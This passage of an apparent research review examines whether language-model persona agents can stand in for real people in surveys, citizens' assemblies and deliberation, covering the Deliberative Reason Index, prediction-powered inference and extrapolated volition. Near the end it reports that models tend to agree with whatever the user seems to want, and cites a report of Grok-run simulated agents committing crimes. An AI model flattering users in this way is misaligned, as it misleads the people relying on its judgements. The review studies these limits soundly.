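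| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel favoured resuming construction at every stage. Among the six models, initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, but after the debate all six had a majority for halting it. GPT-6-luna and Qwen came close to the panel after reading the summaries, but only because their support was falling while the panel's was rising. A comparison at that stage alone would have made both models look accurate.

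The panel's percentages look steady because they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8 per cent of the panel at the start to 3.3 per cent at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming grew from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39. The main change in the real deliberation was that undecided people made up their minds, which agents forced to choose a side can't reproduce. When the researchers added an undecided option, 11 to 67 per cent of the agents chose it at the start, depending on the model, and 0 to 27 per cent at the end. To match the panel's final three-way split, 13 to 29 per cent of the agents would have had to give a different answer.

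In 21 comparisons between real groups whose support for nuclear power differed by more than five points, the models got the direction of the difference right 17 to 21 times, far better than in the Korean policy surveys. The agents' descriptions included each person's party, which language models rely on heavily. The sizes were still wrong, with average errors of 10 to 32 points for a group.

Another experiment tested whom the agents listen to. Each agent received the same argument against its current position under different labels.

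| Share who changed sides when the argument came from | GPT-6-sol | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last statement | 93% | 81–93% |
| No stated source | 75% | 36–91% |
| An expert | 34% | 15–76% |
| Another participant | 18% | 10–57% |

In every model, an argument persuaded fewer agents when it was attributed to a fellow participant than when it had no stated source. By contrast, *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Westwood that found people in deliberating groups were persuaded most effectively by their peers. The agents also deferred to words presented as their own, which fits the monologue results, where an agent that has just written a paragraph for one side treats that side as its own.

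The models' knowledge of the outcome doesn't explain the failure. When asked directly, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model's final result more than 2 points closer to the panel's. In five of the six models, it lowered the agents' initial support for construction by 4 to 26 points, so memory of the real case may have made the simulation look better than it was.

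Reminding each agent of the real respondent's first answer produced final shares of 43 to 54 per cent, which were closer to the panel's. But this mostly reproduces the human data supplied in the reminders. After reading the summaries, 30 to 49 per cent of the reminded agents had reached a different view, and 88 to 100 per cent of these ended on the side named in the reminder.

The simulation was much simpler than the real event. The panel spent three days together, with expert presentations, questions and moderators, while each agent read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters and spoke three times, for two to four sentences. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning. A richer simulation might be more accurate after the debate, but it wouldn't fix the opening survey, where five of the six models were already significantly inaccurate.

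### An index of reasoning together

Comparing opinions before and after a discussion doesn't show whether a group reasoned well or gave in to its loudest member. Niemeyer and colleagues use the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure the reasoning more directly. Before and after a discussion, each participant rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and ranks a small number of policies. At an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest, one consideration was that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs. The policies ranged from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it.

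The index compares the participants two at a time. If a group shares an understanding of how the considerations bear on the choice, two people who see the considerations alike should rank the policies alike, and two who see them differently should differ about the policies to a similar degree. Flechtner gives the formula as

DRI = 1 − (2/m) × the sum over all pairs of |c − p|,

where m is the number of pairs, c is the correlation between two people's ratings of the considerations, and p is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Both are Spearman correlations, which compare orderings and run from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

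Suppose two jurors see the considerations in much the same way, with c = 0.8. They rank the five policies identically except that one juror's first choice is the other's fourth, and vice versa. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of policies. Here D = 3² + 3² = 18 and n = 5, so p = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. With one pair, the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4. Other pairs score very differently:

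| Two jurors | c | p | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons, different policies | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Similar reasons, similar policies | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Opposed reasons, opposed policies | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated reasons, identical policies | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The index therefore doesn't measure consensus. Jurors who disagree about everything can score well if their disagreement about policy follows from their disagreement about the considerations, and jurors who agree on a policy for unrelated reasons score badly. (Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, but this formula goes lower if c and p differ by more than 1.)

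In the Daintree jury, the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues report that political campaigning had divided people over the road before the jury met, although they largely agreed on the considerations. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied, and taking part in one raised it by about 0.11 on average. In a Swedish study, it rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only took the survey twice.

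Five copies of the same person have c = 1 and p = 1 for every pair, so they get a perfect score on the index even without deliberating. This is a problem for simulations, so Flechtner also measures how far apart the members' answers are.

### Simulated citizens' assemblies

*Can LLMs deliberate?*, the benchmark study behind Flechtner's critique, tests groups of five agents on the topics of twelve real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, healthcare and a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It covers 11 configurations of leading models from late 2025. In 660 of the 1,980 runs, the agents answered the survey twice without a discussion, to show how much the answers vary anyway.

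| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Average distance between members' answers before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that distance | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The figures for changes are from runs in which the prompt described good deliberation in detail. An automatic scorer trained on human judgements rated the agents' discussions roughly as highly as those of a real European deliberative poll. The agents' gain in the index was less than a third of the human gain. Both gains are imprecise because there were so few topics. The human gain could plausibly lie between 0.03 and 0.20, and the agents' between zero and 0.08. The gain was largest on the Fremantle bridge, at about 0.24, and negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. The results for single topics were not statistically significant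 after correction for testing many topics at once.

Flechtner interprets the transcripts as agents politely elaborating a position they already share. The agents seldom defend incompatible views or challenge each other's assumptions. People's answers moved closer together during deliberation, while the agents' answers moved slightly apart.

The low starting diversity is weaker evidence about persona agents than it seems, because the agents in these runs had no personas. Apart from two mixed line-ups, each group consisted of five instances of the same model, with identical instructions and the temperature set to zero. Groups that mixed models from different companies reached a distance of only about 9.5, so changing the model is no substitute for describing different people. The agents' similarity may also partly explain the small gain in the index, since a group that already reasons alike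 has less room to improve.

The survey may have kept the agents from changing their opinions. After the discussion, the prompt shows each agent its previous ratings and rankings and asks it to update them. In the Korean debates, a one-line reminder of an earlier position was enough to prevent most changes of opinion. A rerun that hides the earlier answers would show how much of the shortfall comes from this reminder.

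Flechtner also cites a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), who gave the survey to 54 language models and compared their answers with those of 526 people in 24 cases. The people averaged 0.34 on the index and the models 0.18. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases, but only 23 of the 54 models did consistently worse than people. Newer or reasoning models had no clear advantage. The people had an advantage because they answered after deliberating, while the models had no access to the discussions. Deliberation raises the human score by about 0.1, which could account for much of the 0.16 gap.

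### Personas that disagree

To test whether the agents were too similar only because nobody had told them to differ, Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 deliberations on three topics with two models. For each topic, he sorted the real participants into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations, then had a language model describe a viewpoint based on each cluster's most distinctive opinions. Each agent in a group of five got a different viewpoint. These personas contain opinions instead of demographics, which should make them more likely than the Korean personas to start with views close to those of real participants.

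The distance between the agents' answers rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human 18.8. The discussions still didn't resemble human ones:

| Change during deliberation | Persona agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Agreement on policies | −0.008 | +0.104 |
| DRI | −0.058 | +0.099 |

The agents came to agree more about the considerations, almost as much as people did, but not about what to do. Neither the change in policy agreement nor the fall in the index was statistically significant. Flechtner attributes the pattern to agents adjusting their reasons to fit their policies, whereas people do the reverse. The averages don't establish this, because they would look the same if the agents conceded points politely and then kept their original rankings.

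The pilot's design alone could have produced that result. Each agent was prompted to hold its viewpoint consistently in both the survey and the discussion, and the later survey again displayed its earlier answers. The groups were also more divided than the real assemblies. On the energy topic, the five clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 people, yet each supplied one agent in five, including the cluster with only one of the 29 participants. A simulation with clusters in their true proportions and no instruction to stay consistent would be a fairer test of whether more diverse personas deliberate like people.

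### Choosing a leader

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, compared the collective choices that simulated and human groups made after a discussion. They put 748 people in groups of four to discuss a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. Members also said how willing they were to lead, and elected a leader whose score on a further task determined the group's reward. In some groups, members saw each other's names, pronouns and chosen avatars, while in others they saw only animal aliases.

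The researchers then built matching groups of agents from the participants' demographic data and survey answers. The agents read the transcript of the human group's discussion instead of holding their own, then volunteered and voted. The researchers chose this design because, in early trials, discussions written by agents went in directions not found in the human data. Having the real discussion to work from makes the agents' task easier.

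With identities visible, Gemini agents elected the same person as the human group 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The human groups' leaders scored on average 14.5 per cent below the best member of the group, and Gemini's groups had a similar shortfall. Claude agents rarely matched the human choice, but their leaders scored only 2 per cent below the best member. Qian and colleagues say that Gemini mirrors human bias while Claude masks it. Part of Claude's good result may come from agents that were too alike, since electing the best member is easier when several tie for the top score. In 93 per cent of Claude's groups, the top scorers included both a man and someone who was not a man, which requires a tie, compared with 36 per cent of the human groups.

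Hiding people's identities changes the procedure, so the experiment also tests whether findings transfer. The table shows the percentage of groups that elected a man. Every group was balanced between men and others.

| | Identities visible | Identities hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57 | 73 |

Among people, hiding identities brought the result closer to an even split. But with only 88 groups in one condition and 99 in the other, the ten-point drop could be due to chance. A researcher who ran the trial on Gemini would have concluded that aliases make little difference, while one who used GPT or Claude would have found that aliases seemed to favour men. These were small models from early 2025 and their particular biases have probably changed, but the researcher's conclusion about the procedure would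 have depended on the model they chose.

### Simulated debates as a source of arguments

Jang and colleagues and Flechtner both reject simulated deliberation as a stand-in for the public, but they allow other uses of language models. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to identify arguments before real people discuss an issue. Their agents gave a growing number of distinct reasons, and by the end 76 per cent of the agents had given reasons for both sides. An organiser could use a list of these reasons to check that a briefing booklet covers the main considerations. Jang and colleagues also propose software that would let readers follow each argument through the debate without reading full transcripts. Flechtner would allow language models to summarise information, translate, and prompt participants to consider points they might have missed, as long as people judge which reasons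 are good.

Most of the failures in the Korean experiments wouldn't affect a list of arguments, because the list doesn't depend on realistic opinion shares. A briefing can include the case for halting a reactor whether 41 or 71 per cent of the public accepts it. But agents that rarely challenge each other's assumptions may leave out objections that only an unusual person would raise, which are also the ones an organiser is most likely to miss.

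None of these studies has tested this use. The surveys that Jang and colleagues compare their agents with record opinions but not the reasons for them, so they can't show which human arguments the agents missed. A researcher could find out from transcripts of real assemblies by listing the arguments participants made, counting how many appear in simulated debates on the same topic, and checking whose arguments are missing. The comparison should include a single prompt asking a model for the best arguments on every side. The sealed monologues contained reasoning at least as good as the debates', so running a debate may cost more without adding any arguments to the list.

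## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Simulated people misrepresent survey results, individuals and debates, but a researcher can measure their error by comparing their answers with those of a small group of real people, then subtract it from the simulated results. This lets the researcher use thousands of cheap answers from the model without assuming that they are accurate.

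### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version of this idea, designed for any machine-learning system with plentiful but unreliable predictions. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a town would accept a newly drafted statement. A model answers as 10,000 residents, and 68 per cent of its answers are yes. The researcher also asks 100 real residents, chosen at random, and has the model answer as each of them. Of the real residents, 52 per cent say yes, but 70 per cent of their simulated copies do. The model overstates support by 18 points, so the corrected estimate is 68 − 18 = 50 per cent.

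The same sum can be written as 52 − (70 − 68), where the simulation contributes only the difference in brackets. The model predicts slightly more support for the statement among the 100 people in the sample than in the town as a whole, so the method lowers the sample's actual 52 per cent by two points. An error that is the same for everyone cancels out. If the model had overstated everyone's support by another ten points, the figures would be 80 and 78, and the estimate would still be 50 per cent.

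This works only if the real respondents are a random sample of the population, or the researcher reweights them to match it, and the descriptions of the simulated people come from the same population. Invented personas can break the second condition. If a surplus of progressives, like the one in the PERSONA dataset, adds 5 points to the 68 per cent, the corrected figure will also be 5 points too high, because the real sample does not share the surplus. The model also must not have trained on the sample's answers. If it had memorised them, it would reproduce them perfectly, so the researcher would find no error to subtract and report 68 per cent.

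Subtracting the full gap can do harm when the model predicts individuals badly, because the difference between 70 and 68 is then mostly noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight, λ:

estimate = real average − λ × (simulated average for the real sample − simulated average for everyone).

In the example, λ = 1 gives 50 per cent, and λ = 0, which ignores the simulation, gives 52 per cent. The researcher calculates the best weight λ from the data, and the resulting estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the human sample alone.

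### What the simulation is worth

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the variance of this estimate, for n real and N simulated people, as

λ² × Var(simulated) / N + Var(real − λ × simulated) / n.

More simulated people shrink the first term towards zero. The second term depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Let r be the correlation between people's real answers and their simulated ones. The second term is smallest when λ is r times the standard deviation of the real answers divided by that of the simulated answers, and it then equals Var(real) × (1 − r²) / n. The human sample alone would have a variance of Var(real) / n. With unlimited simulated answers, n real respondents are therefore worth

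n / (1 − r²).

| Correlation r | 100 real people count as | Margin of error on an evenly split question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.8 points |
| 0.2 | 104 | 9.6 points |
| 0.5 | 133 | 8.5 points |
| 0.8 | 278 | 5.9 points |
| 0.9 | 526 | 4.3 points |

The simulation reduces the number of human participants needed by a share r², which is 64 per cent at r = 0.8 but only 4 per cent at r = 0.2, roughly the average for Peng and colleagues' digital twins. The weight λ matters a great deal at such low correlations. If r is 0.2 and real and simulated answers are equally spread, setting λ = 1 makes the estimate from 100 people only as precise as one from 62 people without the simulation.

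A model can predict group opinion accurately and still have a low r. Suppose a town has two equal groups, with 60 per cent support for a policy in one and 40 per cent in the other, and the model estimates both figures exactly. If it predicts 0.6 for everyone in the first group and 0.4 for everyone in the second, its predictions correlate with the real answers at only 0.2, because most of the disagreement is within the groups. If it uses those probabilities to draw a random yes or no for each person, the correlation falls to 0.04 and the simulation is almost useless for the correction. Random draws make a more realistic electorate, but the probabilities are better for correcting an average.

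Jessica Hullman (2025) points out in *Validating language models as study participants* that noise in human answers also limits how well any predictor can perform. If people's answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at 0.5, and the changes are random, even a perfect model of their stable opinions would correlate with their answers on one occasion at only about 0.71. Correcting that model's answers with a sample of 100 people would then give at most the precision of surveying 200 people.

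### Gains in practice

Broska, Howes and van Loon call a study that combines real and simulated participants a "mixed subjects design". They added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, the combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. By the formula for an average, this implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the simulated and human decisions. At that correlation, even unlimited simulated decisions would have matched the precision of only about 11,400 human ones.

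Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction with four small language models and three survey questions for Americans, about what they had eaten the previous day, how their standard of living compared with their parents' at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They simulated the answers in four ways, two using prompts and two using fine-tuning. Averaged over the three questions, the estimates were off by 35 to 86 per cent of the true value before correction, depending on the method. After correction with 100 real answers, they were off by 3 to 5 per cent.

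Nearly all of this improvement came from the 100 people, since an average of their answers alone would already have been unbiased. The best weights averaged about 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the simulations had little influence on the corrected figures. Including them increased the effective sample size by 1 to 14 per cent. With the weight λ fixed at 1, every combination of method and question did worse than the human sample alone, equivalent to losing between 14 and 73 per cent of the respondents.

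A single correction can also make the estimate for a particular group worse. When the researchers shifted all of a fine-tuned model's answers to the diet question by the same amount, the error fell in six of the seven groups they report but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women. If a model overstates men's support for a policy by ten points and estimates women's support correctly, the overall correction is five points, which leaves the estimate five points too high for men and five points too low for women. Correcting each group separately avoids this, but it requires real answers from every group, and a random sample of 100 will include only about two members of a 2 per cent minority.

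Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human answers to measure a model's bias reliably would be just as happy to use those answers alone. Many would be if adding simulated answers brought gains of a few per cent. Adding them is more worthwhile when each participant is very expensive, or when a model predicts individuals much better than these models did.

### A model's worth on a question nobody has answered

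For cases where a researcher has no real answers to the new question, Huang and colleagues use similar past questions to measure how many people a model is worth. On 385 questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o did best of eight models and was worth about 58 respondents. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to simulate pupils' right and wrong answers, each model was worth around 20 or fewer. All eight models are now old, but the gap between the two subjects suggests that a model's value on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

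A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly split question. Huang and colleagues' figure of 58 reflects how well a model estimates the average answer to a familiar sort of question. A model can do this well without being able to tell which people will say yes. Prediction-powered inference uses only that second ability, which is why a correlation of 0.2 adds just four respondents to a sample of 100. Because the method deliberately ignores the model's estimate of the average, it stays valid however badly the model misjudges the new question. The figure of 58 holds only if the new question resembles the old ones, and a newly drafted statement may not.

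### Training models on survey results

Better simulations would make both methods more useful, and fine-tuning models on past surveys is a direct way to get them. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a training set called SubPOP from 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners. They used it to fine-tune four models to predict how each group's answers divide among the options.

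Suh and colleagues then tested the models on topics missing from the training data and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Their measure of the distance between predicted and real distributions increases the further the predictions lie from the real answers on an ordered scale.

| Source of the predicted answers | New topics | Different survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
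| Llama-3-70B with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning therefore helps with new questions, although the distance is still about three times that between two human samples. It also helps with new groups. In a smaller model, training closed on average 47 per cent of the gap between prompting and a human sample for the 22 groups in the training data, and 45 per cent for age groups left out of it. The model had also learned to respond to the group in the prompt. Its predictions for one level of education were closer to the real answers of people with similar schooling than to those of people with very different schooling, which was not true of the original model. More data would reduce the distance, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much would bring the distance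 for one of their models down to 0.07.

Later work extends this to experiments, which more closely resemble a comparison of procedures. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a study by Kolluri and colleagues, who trained two small models on about 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants. On experiments outside the training data, the models' prediction errors were 30 and 26 per cent lower than GPT-4o's.

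The gains don't extend to every kind of question. When Krsteski and colleagues trained models on SubPOP and then asked about diet, the uncorrected estimates of daily calories were off by 181 per cent. Training on SubPOP also fits a model only to how each group answers one question at a time, not to which members give which answers or how one person's answers to different questions are related. As the town with two groups shows, a model that reproduces each group's answers perfectly in this sense can still give answers that have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of individuals.

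A researcher with a limited number of human answers must split them between training and correction, since the same answers can't be used for both. With 1,000 answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 to fine-tune the model and 800 to correct it.

### Which votes a researcher can correct

The correction works best on a finished statement. A researcher can show the statement to a random sample of real people, have a model predict the reactions of many more, and use the sample to correct the predicted approval rate. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study a related method that uses simulated answers as extra measurements in an experiment on real people. For example, a researcher might show procedure A's statement to 200 randomly chosen people and procedure B's to another 200, then use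 a model's predictions to adjust for chance differences between the two groups. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with people's actual reactions, this would cut the margin of error on the difference in approval from about 9.8 percentage points to 9.2.

This tests a procedure's output. Correcting the votes that go into it is harder, because the method corrects totals, not individual simulated ballots. If 68 per cent of 10,000 simulated voters approve an option and the corrected figure is 50 per cent, 1,800 of them should have voted differently, but the correction doesn't identify which ones. A corrected total helps even less when a procedure drafts a statement from people's written opinions, because the biased opinions are its input.

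Many voting rules don't need corrected ballots, however, because they reduce the preference profile to a set of averages. An option's Borda score is the average number of points that voters give it, and the Schulze rule uses only the share of voters who prefer each option to each other one. A researcher can correct each of these averages if the real sample has ranked the same options. The number of averages depends on the rule:

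| What the researcher wants to know, with 20 statements | Averages to correct |
|---|---|
| How many people approve one finished statement | 1 |
| Which statement wins under Borda | 20 |
| Which statement wins under the Schulze rule | 190 |
| Whether any group is entitled to veto one statement | 524,287 |

Each average has its own sampling error, so the more averages a result depends on, the more likely it is that an error in one of them changes the result. The corrected figures may also be impossible for any electorate. If 5 per cent of all simulated voters, 3 per cent of the real sample and 10 per cent of the sample's simulated copies approve an option, the full correction gives an approval rate of −2 per cent.

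The veto test needs so many averages because any set of the other 19 statements could be the basis of an objection. A researcher can check one suspected veto by estimating what share of the town prefers eight particular statements to A. But showing that nobody has a veto means checking all half a million sets, and with 100 real voters, some coalitions will look larger than they are by chance. The method as it stands gives no guarantee for the search as a whole.

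Correcting each poll separately also leaves errors in how people's views on different issues are linked. In the example with three issues, the estimated share of people who lose on all three would be as wrong as before. The researcher can correct that estimate directly, but only if each real respondent has answered all three questions.

For all these rules, the real sample must vote on the full list of options. A researcher who has paid 100 people to vote can count their ballots without using the simulation. At the correlations researchers have measured so far, the simulation adds the equivalent of a few more voters.

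### Correcting a deliberation

A researcher could in principle correct the average result of a deliberation, such as how far opinion moves towards a proposal. They would need real groups that deliberate and a simulated copy of each. The sample size would be the number of groups, because people who talk to one another don't change their minds independently. Six hundred people in groups of six would provide 100 results, and r would be the correlation between the real groups' results and their copies' results. No such correlation is available for Jang and colleagues' agents, but the agents reached nearly the same result whether or not they could hear one another, so they would probably predict the effect of a particular group's discussion poorly. The best weight for the simulated results would then be close to zero, and the researcher would in effect rely on the real groups alone.

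Correcting the final vote also does not repair the discussion that led to it. If a simulated participant accepts an argument that a real person would have rejected, everyone who speaks afterwards responds to a concession that the real person would not have made. The discussion also lacks the objections that person would have raised and the replies to them. To correct reactions as they occur, a researcher would need real people's responses to each new argument, which means holding much of the deliberation with real people.

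## Whether simulated people can show what real people would value on reflection

A researcher can correct simulated answers only where some real answers exist. Surveys record what people think now, and deliberative polls record what people think after a few days of study and discussion. Nobody has real answers about extrapolated volition, because nobody has done the extra learning and thinking it would require.

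### The missing benchmark

Researchers can still test a simulation over short periods by recording people's opinions, giving them a month of study, asking again, and checking whether the simulation predicted the changes. A simulation that fails over a month shouldn't be trusted over fifty years. The evidence so far is discouraging, since GPT-4o did no better than a coin toss at predicting whether a person's view would shift in the MIT interviews about healthcare. Passing a one-month test would prove much less than failing it, because a model might only have learned that people move a few points towards expert opinion after a weekend of briefings, which wouldn't help it predict where decades of thought would take them.

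A test over a longer period could train a model only on text written before 1800, have it simulate Americans of that time reflecting on slavery and marriage, and compare the results with what their descendants came to believe. But wars, migration and economic change also altered those beliefs. People in a conquered country who adopt their conqueror's religion, for example, might not have reached it by reflection. A good score would therefore show that the model can predict how beliefs changed, even though people might have reached different conclusions on reflection.

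There may also be no single answer to what people would value on reflection. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the ideas that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help discover and that people build their ethics on a shared human core. One participant in a discussion of Oleg Trott's post *alignment do what i would have wanted you to do*, on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar doubt about individuals. The participant recalls an objection from a commenter called Marcello, that a person's mood when they hear an argument could affect whether they come to trust it. If so, the same person could reflect carefully twice and end up with different values.

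Others in the thread think the idea survives this. One guesses that extrapolation points in a fairly steady direction as people become somewhat smarter and better informed, but may have no definite end point as their intelligence and time grow without limit. Another quotes the commenter orthonormal, who imagines a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussing what an AI should do until a large supermajority backs a plan. Small changes in the setup might produce a different plan, but orthonormal would be fairly happy with a random draw from procedures of this kind. These copies are emulations, which reproduce a whole mind, and a persona agent is far less than that. Another reply, credited in the thread to Yudkowsky and others, is that an AI should act only where people's extrapolated values agree. Such an AI would still act wherever its simulation wrongly showed agreement.

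### What simulation makes possible

In *Digital Homunculi*, the political scientist Špecián argues for testing democratic reforms on simulated people. Deliberative experiments with a few dozen to a few hundred participants often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so researchers try few designs and rarely repeat a trial. He cites simulated agents from 2023 that cost about 50 cents per hour of simulated human time, so a thousand hours of discussion would cost $500 per agent. He suggests exploring many designs in simulation and then testing the most promising ones on people. He also thinks simulations should be compared with the human experiments researchers can afford, which have their own faults. In *A replica for our democracies?*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2025) also note that real trials of deliberation can be expensive, ethically difficult or too small to give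 clear answers.

Simulated people make it possible to run experiments on reflection that are impossible with real people, which is a better reason to use them than cost. A real person can hear six arguments about farming animals for the first time in only one of the 720 possible orders. A researcher can reset a simulated person and test all 720, then repeat the experiment after giving that person the opposite opinion, twice the information or a hundred more rounds of discussion.

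A researcher can also create artificial voters and choose their considered values. Of 100 voters, 60 might accept a proposal once they have heard a certain fact, while 40 reject it whatever they hear. A procedure that extrapolates values should report a split of 60 to 40. If it reports a consensus, it has a fault, which the researcher can detect without knowing anything about real people. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia used artificial populations with known preferences in much this way. A simple program can play these voters, which avoids the question of how a language model would interpret its instructions. Passing the test shows only that the procedure can recover values the researcher assigned.

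The cause of a failure is harder to identify when a language model plays the voters. If the outcome depends on which argument came first, the problem may come from the simulated voters, since models are sensitive to order in ways people are not. But if Marcello is right, people are sensitive to order too, and a procedure that doesn't protect against this would also have trouble with real voters. The failure is then a good reason to redesign the procedure or to test it on real people with the arguments in different orders.

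### Agreement that comes from the model

Flechtner warns that agents may converge because they were already similar, and that this should not be mistaken for integrating different views. The models learned from overlapping text and went through similar training, so their agents may share a framework before they interact. A clear example is the Korean agents who reached nearly the same positions whether or not they could hear one another.

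Such agreement is weak evidence, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that real people would converge on some question after long reflection, and that simulated agents converge on 95 per cent of the questions where people would and 90 per cent of those where people wouldn't. Seeing the agents converge should then raise the estimate to only 31 per cent, while seeing them stay divided should lower it to 18 per cent. Lasting disagreement is more informative because these agents so rarely disagree. It loses that value if the prompt reminds them of their original opinions, since a single line of this kind kept nearly all the Korean agents from changing their minds.

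*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) argues that an AI aligned with human values neither requires nor produces agreement on every issue, since people already live with different preferences without conflict. Designers therefore don't need to treat it as a failure if a simulated population is still divided after a thousand rounds, because that division may be the correct result.

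Results can also depend heavily on the choice of model. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a startup that ran five simulated societies, each controlled by a different model. Claude's was the safest, while Grok's agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. A simulation in which everyone comes to agree on animal rights is as poor a source of evidence about humans as one in which everyone dies within four days, even though its result is easier to believe.

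### Values that nobody has written down

Language models learn from what people have already written, and most of that records opinions that nobody examined for long. Suppose a base model is prompted to do what a certain person would have wanted after careful thought. A participant in the LessWrong thread argues that, because of how it was trained, the model will produce the text most likely to follow such a prompt on the internet rather than work out what the person would have wanted.

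One participant argues that a model that predicts text well will sometimes also be correct. It can prove that there are infinitely many primes, because correct proofs are common online. But nobody knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprint for one online is fictional or wrong, and the model will write another like it. Another participant replies that models absorb the explicit and tacit knowledge of millions of authors, and that a better algorithm would absorb it better. The first agrees but says a more capable model would only be better at recognising which prompts are followed by fiction.

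The argument is about base models steered only by prompts. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, and Flechtner credits this method with most of the recent progress in reasoning. A model trained this way can go beyond anything in its training text. But the method needs answers that a person or program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and questions about extrapolated volition have no such answers. A developer could only reward an answer for sounding convincing or for fitting what people think today.

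Some of what people write is reflective. Philosophers set out their reasons at length, and some people write memoirs about leaving a religion or changing sides in politics. A model can learn from these how some people change their minds. But the people who write them are unusual, and a model that relies on them may have a simulated widowed nurse change her mind for a philosopher's reasons. Špecián concedes a similar problem, that simulations may mislead when a situation is rare or absent in the training data. His example is quadratic voting, where casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits. The problem is milder there because at least some people have tried quadratic voting.

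### When a model checks its own estimate

A researcher might have a model estimate what a town would value on reflection, then show the estimate to simulated residents and count how many accept it. If the same model does both jobs, its mistakes will look like confirmed findings. Suppose real residents, after long reflection, would divide evenly over whether an AI system may overrule parents on a child's medical treatment, but the model's training leads it to predict nearly universal opposition. It estimates that 90 per cent would be opposed, and about 90 per cent of its simulated residents are. The figures match because they come from the same model, and they would still match if the true figure were 10 per cent. Voting trials that use one model in every role have the same weakness, but researchers can check those trials with human voters. They can't do that here because no human has done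 the reflection that the check would need.

Using another company's model as the judge helps only if it makes different errors. Flechtner cites work by Song, Zheng and Xu on a "shared illusion", in which language-model judges agree because they respond to the same surface features.

Researchers can at least check whether the personas would reject a wrong estimate of their considered values. They could show each persona the model's account of those values, an account written for somebody else, and its own account with the main conclusion reversed. If 90 per cent accept the first and 80 per cent accept the reversed one, acceptance is very weak evidence that an account is correct. This could well happen, because models tend to agree with whatever the user seems to want. If the personas reject the false accounts, the model portrays each person consistently, though the portrayal may still be wrong.

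### What varying the simulation can rule out

Without a benchmark, researchers can change parts of the simulation and check whether the result stays the same. Each change rules out one explanation for the result but leaves another possible.

| What varies | What an unchanged result rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A peculiarity of one model produced the result | All the models share an error |
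| The starting opinions | The result repeats the opinions the agents began with | Every agent drifts to the model's default |
| The order of the arguments | Whichever argument came first or last decided the result | The agents ignore the arguments |

If three models each answer 30 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly and their errors are independent, they are right 93 per cent of the time when all three agree. If they always make the same errors, they agree on everything and are right 70 per cent of the time. Researchers usually find out where a group of models lies between these extremes by comparing the models' errors, which requires an answer key. Disagreement is easy to interpret because it means that at least one model is wrong or that the question has more than one acceptable answer.

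Varying the starting opinions can be misleading. In the Korean debates, most rooms ended with similar opinions regardless of where they started. An advocate of extrapolated volition would hope to see this convergence in real people, but in the simulation it was a symptom of the fault.

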